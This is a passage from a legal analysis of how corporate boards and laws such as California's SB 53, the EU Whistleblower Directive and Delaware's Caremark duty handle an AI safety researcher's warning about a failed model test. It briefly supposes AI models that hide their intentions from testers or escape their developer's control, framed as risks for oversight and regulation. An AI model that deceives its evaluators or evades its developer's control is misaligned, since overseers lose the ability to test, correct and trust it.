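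That part of the ruling matters most for employees. Zurn listed the missing route with several other gaps and weighed them together. She did not hold that every company needs a hotline from factory workers to the board, and a board with a working safety committee might have defended itself successfully without one. Still, a board that relies entirely on executives for bad news about its most dangerous product has a weaker defence than one that also hears from staff.

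The shareholders alleged that the directors then treated the Lion Air crash as an anomaly and a problem for the company's reputation, and that they put off their own investigation while regulators carried out theirs and the plane kept flying. Zurn accepted the allegations as true, as judges do when defendants ask them to dismiss a case, and they were never tested at trial.

The case settled for $237.5 million, which JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* calls "staggering". The directors' insurers paid it to Boeing, and passengers' families had to pursue their own claims. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsperson programme, in which someone outside the normal chain of command receives complaints from employees who do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The programme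 fixed part of what Zurn had criticised, but it covered only some of the workforce, and Boeing adopted it as a term of the settlement.

### A letter before the second crash

At least one person, Ed Pierson, wrote to Boeing's board between the two crashes. He had been a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers, missing parts and rising defects, and recommended stopping the production line. They met the next month. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, says he mentioned military operations that had shut down over less, and the executive replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired in August.

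After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, and the company's general counsel phoned him in January. Pierson asked for a team of specialists to examine the factory's records and interview its workers. On 14 February 2019, a company lawyer replied that Boeing had considered his information and found nothing in its data to suggest hidden quality or safety problems. So he had received an outcome and a brief reason, but not the assessment he wanted. On 19 February he wrote to the board, described his earlier reports and asked for urgent action. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed 19 days later, before anyone had responded. According to The Daily Beast's *Ed Pierson, Boeing Whistleblower, Raised Concerns About 737 Max Production Issues*, he said the board had not replied even after the crash.

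Pierson gave Congress the letter as an exhibit to his testimony, so there is good evidence that he sent it, but it is less clear who read it. The letter seems to conflict with the court's statement that employees' complaints did not reach the directors. The statement could still be right if someone at Boeing's headquarters opened the letter and did not pass it on. In that case, the letter illustrates the lack of a route for employees' complaints to reach the board. If the directors did read it, they had a detailed written warning from a former manager after one of Boeing's planes had crashed into the Java Sea.

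It is not clear that a prompt response would have prevented the second crash. Pierson worried about how Boeing built the planes, while investigators and regulators focused on how it designed the software. He suspected that production faults might explain the false sensor readings, and complained that no one would investigate this.

### Directors who respond badly

Two 2023 rulings by Vice Chancellor Travis Laster on sexual harassment at McDonald's show how much difference a response makes. In January he let a claim proceed against David Fairhurst, the former global head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread harassment and harassed colleagues himself. Laster held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility, and that it includes reporting red flags to their superiors. An executive in charge of testing who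 suppresses a researcher's report can therefore breach this duty even if the directors never learn of it.

In March, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors. He accepted that red flags had reached them, since workers had gone on strike over harassment and filed formal complaints, and a senator had written to the company. But the directors had responded by hiring outside consultants, revising the company's policies and introducing new training. Directors who try to fix a problem are not consciously ignoring it, even if shareholders could argue that they did too little and acted too late.

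The TransUnion decision of October 2024 goes further in the directors' favour. In 2017 the credit-reporting company accepted an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, over misleading advertisements. It agreed to pay $13.9 million in redress to customers and a $3 million penalty, and to change how it sold its services. The company sent the regulator a plan for the changes. Its lawyers had advised the board that the changes could wait until the regulator stated that it did not object. The company waited for that statement, but the regulator never issued one. More than a year later the regulator began a new examination, and later alleged that TransUnion had broken the order in several respects, including the type size of a disclaimer and a missing check box.

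Shareholders argued that the directors had knowingly let the company break the law for profit. Vice Chancellor Will disagreed in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation* (2024). Managers had kept the board informed throughout, the company had made many of the changes the order required, and the dispute was about how to read the order. "Imperfect compliance is not bad faith," she wrote. According to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Emphasizes the High Burden of Pleading Oversight Claim* (2024), even steps that are "inadequate, delayed or misguided" weigh against such a claim.

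A year later, in Brewer v. Turner, the same court set a limit on that tolerance in a case about a whistleblower's complaint. In November 2019 the board of Regions Financial, which owns Regions Bank, received a draft legal complaint from Jeffrey Lee, its former deputy general counsel. Lee said that the company had passed him over for promotion because he was a man and had dismissed him for questioning its overdraft fees. He also explained in detail which rules the fees broke. Regions reached a confidential settlement with him within two weeks but kept charging the fees until July 2021. It later paid $191 million under an agreement with the same federal regulator, including $141 million to repay illegal charges and a $50 million penalty.

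In *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain why Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to dismiss a shareholder's suit in September 2025. Delaware judges have often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. Lee, the whistleblower in this case, also had an obvious grievance. But his job had included identifying legal risks, his complaint was specific, and he had sent it to the board's audit committee. McCormick inferred that the directors knew what it contained.

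The directors replied that they had discussed the complaint, hired a law firm to investigate and widened the remit of an internal working group. Under earlier decisions this would probably have been enough. But McCormick thought it conceivable that they had kept the illegal fees going while managers looked for other income to replace them, which would make the delay deliberate. Ducayet and Armbruster write in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level "Red Flag"* that hiring outside lawyers without timely correction does not automatically defeat an inference of bad faith. The directors tried to appeal before the case went further, but the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in December 2025, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*.

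Directors must consider a credible warning of serious illegality and act on it in good faith, but they owe that duty to the company, so they can fulfill it without ever telling the person who warned them what they did. McDonald's directors won dismissal because of what they did about harassment, and Laster did not ask whether they had replied to anyone. Regions dealt with the man who complained faster than it dealt with the problem he reported, and its settlement with him did not protect its directors.

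### What this means for the researcher's letter

The researcher's letter would probably count as a red flag. Like Lee's, it comes from someone whose job is to find the kind of problem she reports, it gives specifics, and she sent it straight to the directors. She also attached the test results, which makes it harder to dismiss as a bare accusation. The signatures of colleagues who write billing software add little, but those of the other testers might add a lot.

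The users' letter could also count as a warning. In Garfield v. Allen (2022), the Court of Chancery considered a shareholder's letter accusing a board of breaking the company's rules on executive pay. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the judge saw the danger in letting plaintiffs create red flags by letter and then sue over them, but said that the source of a warning does not matter if the directors knew of a serious problem and consciously ignored it. Directors can much more easily disbelieve a letter in good faith when it comes from strangers with no data, but these users have the same facts as the researcher.

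Directors who set up a safety committee and read its reports will rarely lose a claim that they had no reporting system. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors make such a loss even less likely at a large developer. The researcher's letter therefore matters mainly as a red flag, and the directors' legal position depends on what they do after receiving it.

Suppose the directors order a second test, find the model safe and release it without replying to the employee who warned them. They have met the duty of oversight even if the second test was wrong. They are also fairly safe from liability if they sincerely conclude that the framework's threshold measures something slightly different from what she tested. Such a disagreement would resemble the one over TransUnion's disclaimers.

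The directors are at greater legal risk if they accept that the model exceeds the threshold and order the missing safeguards, but let the model go on sale in the meantime because a rival is about to launch. The Regions board allegedly did something close to this. The law firm's invoice did not help the Regions directors, and an engineering team's work plan might not help an AI company's board either. A sincere three-week delay in fixing a fault carries less risk if the engineers cannot fix it faster.

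If the directors decide to ignore the threshold altogether, they may be liable even if they neglected nothing. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so an unqualified breach of the framework can also break the law. Under a line of Delaware cases, including one about the mining company Massey Energy, directors act disloyally if they knowingly make the company break the law, even if they honestly expect it to profit. The business judgment rule does not protect that decision, so the directors could breach their duty to the company even if they considered the researcher's letter for two days and kept excellent minutes.

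An unread letter does not clearly establish a breach. If an assistant files it by mistake, the directors have not knowingly ignored it, and one lost letter does not prove that the company has no reporting system. A shareholder would need evidence that the directors knew such letters were going unread and did nothing about it. A test that depends on knowledge puts directors who keep themselves informed at a disadvantage, because they receive more red flags than those who do not. Marchand reduces this disadvantage for the most important risks but does not remove it.

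### Is AI safety mission critical?

Judges expect more of a board when a risk is "mission critical", but they have not defined the term precisely. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, finds "no clear yardstick" in the cases and infers from them that the risk must concern a company's core business or one of its key operations. Its list of situations in which shareholders might bring an oversight claim over AI starts with companies whose business is essentially AI. Meson would ask whether an AI system bears on a risk that is core to the company's business or its legal obligations, and not just whether it could produce something harmful.

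Most of this commentary is about banks, hospitals and employers that use AI. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, for example, advises boards to begin with an inventory of the AI systems in their company. The case for a duty of oversight is stronger at a frontier developer because the model is its product, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. A board that had no regular way of learning whether the company's models were dangerous would be hard to defend under *Marchand*.

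The comparison with AI companies is weaker because Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety rules and government inspection, so a judge could tell what their directors should have been monitoring. Tests can also establish whether an ice-cream factory has listeria, but researchers disagree about which tests show that an AI model is dangerous. A board that follows one respectable school of thought over another is not acting in bad faith.

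The label does not lower the standard of proof either. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the legal test unchanged and mainly affects the evidence of good faith, such as minutes, periodic reviews and clear routes for escalating problems. He also describes a new use for employees' complaints, now that many companies rely on AI to detect misconduct and to filter internal complaints before they reach the board. An employee who reports a serious problem that the software missed also gives the directors evidence that the software may be failing. If they keep trusting it without checking, they may be ignoring a warning about both their reporting system and the original problem.

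### Dangers that break no law

Suppose the researcher's letter had reported something that the framework does not mention, such as a model that hides its intentions from its testers, and that no statute barred the company from releasing the model. The directors would have good reason to read the letter, but they probably would not breach the duty of oversight by ignoring it.

Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the danger that the company is breaking the law, from business risk, the danger that a lawful activity turns out badly. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly overlooked warnings about the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. The losses were enormous, but they came from bad investments, and judging investments was the board's job. According to Dechert, the court repeated in TransUnion that ignored risks must amount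 to "legal violations so obvious and material" that disregarding them is bad faith.

No company may break the law, so directors who tolerate illegality are not pursuing any legitimate aim of the company. Lawful risk is different, because shareholders invest so that the company will take risks. If judges could punish boards for lawful risks that went wrong, they would be reviewing business decisions with hindsight, which the business judgment rule exists to prevent.

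The objection to limiting the duty to legal violations is that a disaster can destroy a company just as completely when no law is broken. A board that ignores proof of an uncontrollable model looks no more loyal than one that ignores proof of illegal overdraft fees, and it may do far more harm. Statutes also tend to lag behind new technology, so the duty is weakest for the newest dangers.

The closest case arose from a hack that the software company SolarWinds disclosed in 2020. Hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update that the company sent to thousands of customers. Shareholders accused the directors of neglecting cybersecurity. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like SolarWinds, but dismissed the suit. The company had not broken the law, and the harm came from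 criminals outside it. He allowed that one might "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable without any illegality, but said that this case did not qualify.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics suggests that an AI system could be that extreme hypothetical, given how severe some of the risks are. It also reads the decision as leaving room for liability where a company relies heavily on the system, the risk is widespread, and non-binding industry standards call for action. That reading is possible, but it draws a lot from a case that the shareholders lost. The decision more clearly helps the defence if strangers use a model to attack power stations, because there too the harm would come from criminals outside the company. A model that escapes its developer's control is a better candidate, since no outsider need be involved.

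Statutes such as SB 53 partly close the gap because they turn some safety risks into legal risks. The researcher's letter describes a breach of a framework that the company must obey, so her colleagues who own shares could argue that the directors ignored illegality. Oddly, a developer that publishes precise thresholds exposes its directors to a greater risk of being sued than one that publishes vague aspirations, because employees can report a definite breach and shareholders can sue over it. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is only $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, so a suit worth bringing would probably have to rest on the damage that followed the release rather than on the fine.

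### How often these suits succeed

Critics of the duty of oversight usually say that plaintiffs rarely win. Weinstein and colleagues write that courts historically dismissed these claims "almost invariably" at the first stage. They give no percentage, but the individual cases support their general point.

Since Marchand, more claims have survived motions to dismiss. Besides Blue Bell, Boeing and Regions, they include suits over a drug company's clinical trial and a pharmaceutical distributor's handling of syringes. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery allows another Caremark claim to proceed beyond motion* describes another from September 2025, against former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt company. The alleged lack of a reporting system there was "about as close to an utter failure" as possible. Weinstein and colleagues think the court has become more receptive to these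 claims, but only when the facts as a whole strike it as extreme.

A suit can also fail after surviving a motion to dismiss. In the syringe case, the distributor AmerisourceBergen appointed a new director as a one-person committee to decide whether the suit served the company's interests. He decided it did not, and in 2023 the court accepted his conclusion and ended the case.

Shareholders also need evidence of what the directors knew, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. In the Regions case, the bank had blacked out most of the minutes about the law firm's report, and McCormick would not assume that the hidden parts helped the directors. But a shareholder who can't get even redacted minutes may have no case. The researcher could supply part of the missing evidence, since she can prove what she sent and when.

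The duty may have more effect through lawyers' advice than through judgments. After Regions, Weinstein and colleagues told boards to take detailed complaints from people with compliance roles seriously, follow up on any investigation, and record what they did and why. They also warned that insurance may not cover directors who act in bad faith. A general counsel who has read that advice will probably show the directors the researcher's letter, and they will probably discuss it, but this duty gives the general counsel no reason to tell the researcher that they did.

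Even a board that completely ignores an employee's safety warning faces little legal risk under the duty of oversight unless something goes wrong. Shareholders need a loss to sue over, and courts look for what practitioners call a "corporate trauma", such as a crash, an outbreak or a nine-figure settlement. If the company sells the AI model she warned about and no harm follows, the directors may have breached their duty without anyone being able to do much about it.

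## Laws that require a reply to the person who reports

Delaware's duty of oversight gives directors a reason to read the researcher's letter but not to answer it. California's SB 53 does require a reply. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to run an internal reporting channel for certain employees and send a monthly update to anyone who reports a danger through it. This duty falls on the company rather than its directors, and it covers a narrow range of people and dangers.

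### Who can use California's channel

The duty applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Few developers publish how much computing power they use, so others may have met them.

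Within such a company, the channel is for covered employees, who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) that causes injury or loss of property. LawAI notes that anyone working on the company's information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such a theft, so the term "covered employees" could include a large share of the staff. A court could also limit it to safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. The statute's wording gives some support to the broad reading, because the whistleblower chapter counts a theft that causes only loss of property, whereas the chapter on reporting incidents to the state requires death or bodily injury.

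The whistleblower provisions do not cover contractors, whom legislators removed while the bill was under consideration, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, so a tester at an outside firm could have the same results as the researcher but no right to an update.

Her colleagues who write billing software probably have no right to a reply either. LawAI thinks any employee can most likely use the channel to report a violation of the law, but leaves open whether companies will let them use it.

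### Which dangers count

A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief in a violation of the act or in a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

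- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to count under the definition, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not count either. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that such activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

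The researcher's test shows that the model gives people too much help with attacks on critical infrastructure. This definition does not cover that danger if a person directs the attack, however many people it would hurt. To meet the definition, she would need evidence that the model could carry out most of the attack on its own.

Otherwise she has to rely on a violation of the act, which requires the company to comply with its own framework. But the model is not on sale yet, and the channel is for reports that the company "violated" the act, not that it is about to. The company could also argue that a threshold for human-directed attacks is a voluntary extra, because the required framework covers only catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

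These arguments should not prevent her from using the reporting channel, because she can be honestly mistaken about the law and still report in good faith. They matter more if the company punishes her, since the act protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief.

### What the company must tell her

The researcher wrote to the board, but SB 53 requires updates only for reports made through the company's internal process. Unless the company treats letters to directors as part of that process, it could leave hers unanswered without breaching this section. She would be wise to submit the same report through the internal process on the same day.

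The channel must accept anonymous reports, so the company needs a way to reply without knowing the person's name, such as a web page opened with a code. LawAI thinks companies could probably identify many of these people anyway, especially if only a small group can use the channel. The act does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify them.

The monthly update has to cover the company's investigation and its response, but the section sets no standard or deadline for the investigation. A company might comply for several months in a row by writing "Our review is continuing." It need not give reasons. The employee has no right to meet the directors, to appeal, or to have the release delayed until the company answers. Her best argument against empty updates is that the internal process must be "reasonable", though the act does not define the word. LawAI would have preferred more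 detail, because employees may not trust a channel run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive they want to report.

The directors must at least receive the employee's report. The statute requires the company to share "the disclosures and responses" themselves with officers and directors each quarter, so a one-line summary would arguably not be enough, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the quarterly report as "summaries".

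The exception for accused people releases the company from its duty to share a report with any officer or director the report accuses, but does not forbid sharing it with them. If the report accuses every director, the company does not have to show it to any of them. A researcher who writes "the board is knowingly breaking the framework" could therefore lose her guaranteed route to the board. She would keep it if she instead wrote "the head of testing is breaking the framework".

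### Who can make the company reply

SB 53 does not name anyone who can enforce the monthly update. Greenberg Traurig notes that the attorney general can seek the act's $1 million penalties, but the California Legislature limited these to certain failures under another part of the act: missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and non-compliance with the framework. A missed update is not on the list. LawAI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower rules at $10,000.

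The researcher can reasonably argue that she has a right to sue for the update herself. The section lets a court award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins an action "for a violation of this section", and the duty to send updates is in that section. It also lets a covered employee ask for an injunction. In Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino (2010), the California Supreme Court refused to let an employee sue directly under a Labor Code section on tips because the Legislature had not clearly shown an intent to create that right. A provision on plaintiffs' fees is better evidence of such intent than anything in the tips section.

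The company would reply that these remedies are for retaliation, which the neighbouring rule on the burden of proof plainly deals with. No court appears to have settled the point. If she is right, the company owes her the update in the full sense, but winning would probably get her only the update and her legal costs, and the lawsuit could well reveal her identity.

### The European Union's three-month rule

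The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers far more employers than SB 53 and requires a fuller reply, but allows more time for it. The directive, which member states implement through their own laws, requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the company must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If the company never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days end.

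osapiens' *Whistleblower Protection*, a software vendor's guide, describes this feedback as being on the outcome of the investigation. The Directive is less demanding than that. It defines feedback as information on the action that the company plans or has taken, and on the grounds for it, so a company that is still investigating after three months can report that. But it does have to explain itself, which SB 53 does not require. "We closed the case because a second test put the model below the threshold" would be enough, while "we closed the case" would not.

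German law allows a company to give feedback only to the extent that this does not interfere with its inquiries or harm the rights of people named in the report. An employee who accuses an executive may therefore learn little about what happened to the executive.

The Directive does not require anyone to inform the board, so SB 53 does more on that point. The Directive also lets member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

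The Directive does not oblige member states to penalise companies that fail to give feedback. The pressure on the company comes from the risk of publicity instead. A worker who has reported to a public authority, with or without reporting internally first, can disclose the matter publicly and keep her legal protection if nobody takes appropriate action in time. SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Staying silent is therefore riskier for an employer in the EU than for one covered by SB 53, provided that the authority also does nothing.

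The Directive applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends it to infringements of that act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who reported such infringements could not automatically rely on the Directive's protection until 2 August 2026. Some member states may take longer to apply it, according to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

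A report about a breach of the AI Act does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so a worker can report a release before it happens. It does not cover a danger that breaks no rule, but SB 53 does if the danger is large enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a report about missing safeguards has a good chance of qualifying.

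A worker can also bypass the company and report to the European Commission's AI Office through its reporting tool. According to eucrim, the office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days, saying within 14 whether it can handle the case, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. California's attorney general can also receive reports from covered employees, but SB 53 does not require him to answer them. From 2027 he must publish a yearly summary of the reports without names.

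### Older rules on complaints

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for the "receipt, retention, and treatment" of complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit such concerns anonymously. Because the committee consists of independent directors, this duty falls on board members.

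But Congress did not define "treatment", and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose not to prescribe particular procedures. A committee can investigate every complaint, reply to none, and still comply. The act would help the researcher only if her company were listed and the safety problem affected its accounts, for example because managers had hidden a likely liability.

The SEC was much more exact in 17 CFR Part 205, a rule for lawyers written under the same act. If a lawyer who represents a company before the SEC comes across credible evidence of a material violation of securities law or a material breach of fiduciary duty, she must ordinarily report it to the company's chief legal officer. That officer must look into it and tell her either why there was no violation or what the company is doing about it. If she does not receive an "appropriate response" within a reasonable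 time, she must take the evidence to the audit committee, or to the full board if the company has no suitable committee.

A response satisfies the rule if it lets the lawyer reasonably believe that there is no violation, or that the company has taken suitable steps to stop, prevent or remedy one. The company can also satisfy the rule by having another lawyer review the evidence, with the directors' consent, and then either carrying out that lawyer's recommendations or learning that it has an arguable defence. Simply telling the lawyer who reported the evidence that the matter is in hand would not be enough.

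If SB 53 used that definition, the company would have to address the failed threshold in its reply. If it did not reply, the report would go to the board within a reasonable time, rather than at the next quarterly report. But the definition suits lawyers better than AI researchers. Lawyers work from a shared body of law and can face professional discipline for misusing the procedure. Researchers disagree about what a safety test proves, and some might reject any answer that ends in a release. Lawyers also cannot sue for a response under Part 205, because only the SEC can enforce it.

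English law has a duty to respond that employees can enforce themselves, though awkwardly. W. A. Goold (Pearmak) Ltd v. McConnell (1995) concerned two jewellery salesmen whose pay fell after their employer changed its sales methods. They complained to their manager and then to a new managing director, without result. When they tried to see the chairman, his secretary told them to arrange it through the managing director, and they resigned. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that their contracts contained an implied term that the employer would reasonably and promptly give them an opportunity to obtain redress of any grievance. Because the company had broken that term, the salesmen could treat themselves as dismissed and claim compensation.

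Under the current code of practice from Acas, the British conciliation service, an employer should meet the employee without unreasonable delay, give its decision in writing and allow an appeal. If the employer unreasonably ignores the code and the employee wins a related claim, such as one for unfair dismissal, the tribunal can increase the award by up to 25 per cent. A researcher in London could use this procedure to complain that her manager had overruled her test results. She would get a meeting as well as an answer, which neither SB 53 nor the Directive gives her.

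It is less clear whether a danger to strangers counts as a grievance, since the salesmen in Goold were complaining about their own pay. An employee also usually has to resign before she can get a remedy for a breach of the implied term, and by then she no longer works on the model she was worried about. American courts have no comparable general rule, and most American employees work at will, meaning either side can end the job at any time.

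### Illinois, New York and Congress

Illinois followed California with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an intermediate text, repeats California's anonymous channel, monthly update and quarterly report almost word for word. The final act may require more, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the features that distinguish the Illinois law.

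An employee in Illinois would find it harder to enforce the update and would have nobody obvious to complain to if it never arrived. The engrossed bill expressly creates no private right of action, and BillTrack50's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes the same clause. As in California, the attorney general's list of penalties does not cover the reporting channel.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to both laws, but it does not appear to require an internal channel or a reply. Employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, as LawAI notes, protects reports of a significant danger to even one person. That law usually requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before they go to a public body, but it does not require the employer to reply.

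The main federal proposal would not require an answer either. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect employees who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and it was still in committee in June 2026. An employer could comply by leaving the employee in her job, even if it did nothing about her warning.

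Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the bill might not cover evaluators who test models under contract or employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53. Their organisation, AIWI, supports AI whistleblowers. Its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also protect public disclosure where reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. As in the EU, this would give companies a reason to respond even without a duty to do so.

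### Could federal law displace the state rules?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could abolish the monthly update requirement, but it has not done so. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order itself does not repeal them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft that would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics saw little difference between federalizing the laws and abolishing them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's monthly update might have survived because it is in the state's Labor Code, and states would have kept their labour protections. The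 U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also had a section against retaliation.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and openness about risks. A requirement to reply to an employee does not obviously fit any of these categories, though a company might argue that an internal warning counts as incident reporting. The bill might also leave existing laws in place, since it bars only "new" obligations.

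On 19 November Trahan proposed changing that clause so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. If the bill itself does not require a reply, California's update should count as more protective, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, an industry representative asked for one national standard and a Utah legislator defended the states' freedom to act, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

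The update requirement could also remain in force but become less useful. If a federal law replaced California's rules on frameworks and incidents, employees would have no state violation left to report, only a catastrophic danger as SB 53 defines it. The researcher's case rests mainly on the framework, so she might be unable to use the channel even though nobody had repealed it.

### The replies in the example, by date

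Suppose the researcher submits her report through the channel and writes to the board on Monday 1 March 2027. The company plans to release the model on 14 April. A colleague at its Dublin subsidiary, which has more than 50 workers, files the same report there on the morning of 1 March. Irish law lets him ask in writing for further feedback every three months until the company closes the case, according to Bird & Bird's survey of national rules.

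Suppose also that both reports qualify, that the company last shared reports with its directors in February, and that the months in SB 53 are counted from the date of the report, although the act does not specify this. Then, before the release, the researcher is entitled to one update and her colleague to one acknowledgement. The researcher's 30-day deadline has no legal effect.

| Date in 2027 | Owed to the researcher under SB 53 | Owed to her colleague under the Directive and Irish law |
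|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Nothing | Acknowledgement |
| 31 March (her 30 days end) | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 April | First monthly update | Nothing |
| 14 April (planned release) | Nothing, and no right to a delay | Nothing, and no right to a delay |
| 1 May | Second update | Nothing |
| 1 June | Third update | Nothing |
| 8 June | Nothing | Last day for feedback, with grounds, if the company acknowledged the report on 8 March |
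| 30 June | Nothing to her, but the last day for the company to share her report with its directors | Nothing, and no duty to inform the board |
| 8 September | Nothing that day, though monthly updates may still be due | Further feedback, if he asked for it in writing and the case is still open |

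## Protection from retaliation

If the company dismisses the researcher on 22 March 2027, three weeks after she reports the failed test and before her first monthly update is due, she has a much stronger legal claim than if it had kept her on and ignored her. Courts in American whistleblower cases usually decide whether an employer punished someone for a report. How the employer handled the problem matters mainly as evidence, so an employer can win even if it never replied, or lose even if it fixed the problem.

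The paint maker PPG took the second risk. Wallen Lawson, who looked after its products in Lowe's home-improvement stores, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the stores would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson reported this twice through an anonymous ethics line and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and ordered the practice to stop, but left the same supervisor in charge of Lawson. A few months later it dismissed Lawson, citing his performance. He still had a retaliation claim, even though PPG had acted on his complaint.

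### What an employee has to prove

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry from retaliation. To use it, an employee must show that she made a protected report, that the company knew or suspected she had, that it took action against her, and that the report contributed to that action. A claim under SB 53 requires much the same proof.

Whether a report is protected depends on its subject and on who receives it. Under section 1102.5, the researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a breach of the law, but she does not have to be right. The section does not cover a danger that breaks no law, but SB 53 protects covered employees who report such a danger if it is large enough. Because the release has not happened yet, the researcher would be safer if she could also point to something the company has already done, such as publishing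 a safety statement that her results contradict. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that the reasonable cause requirement can leave people who report anonymously unprotected. An employee with an honest but poorly founded fear can use SB 53's internal channel correctly and still have no claim under the act if the company identifies and dismisses her.

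The report must go to a public authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Directors supervise the chief executive, who supervises everyone else, so a letter to the board should qualify. An OpenAI employee who writes only to the foundation's safety committee is less clearly protected, because the committee belongs to a separate legal entity, although it can halt the company's releases. A report still counts if the recipient already knew about the problem. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protected a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her.

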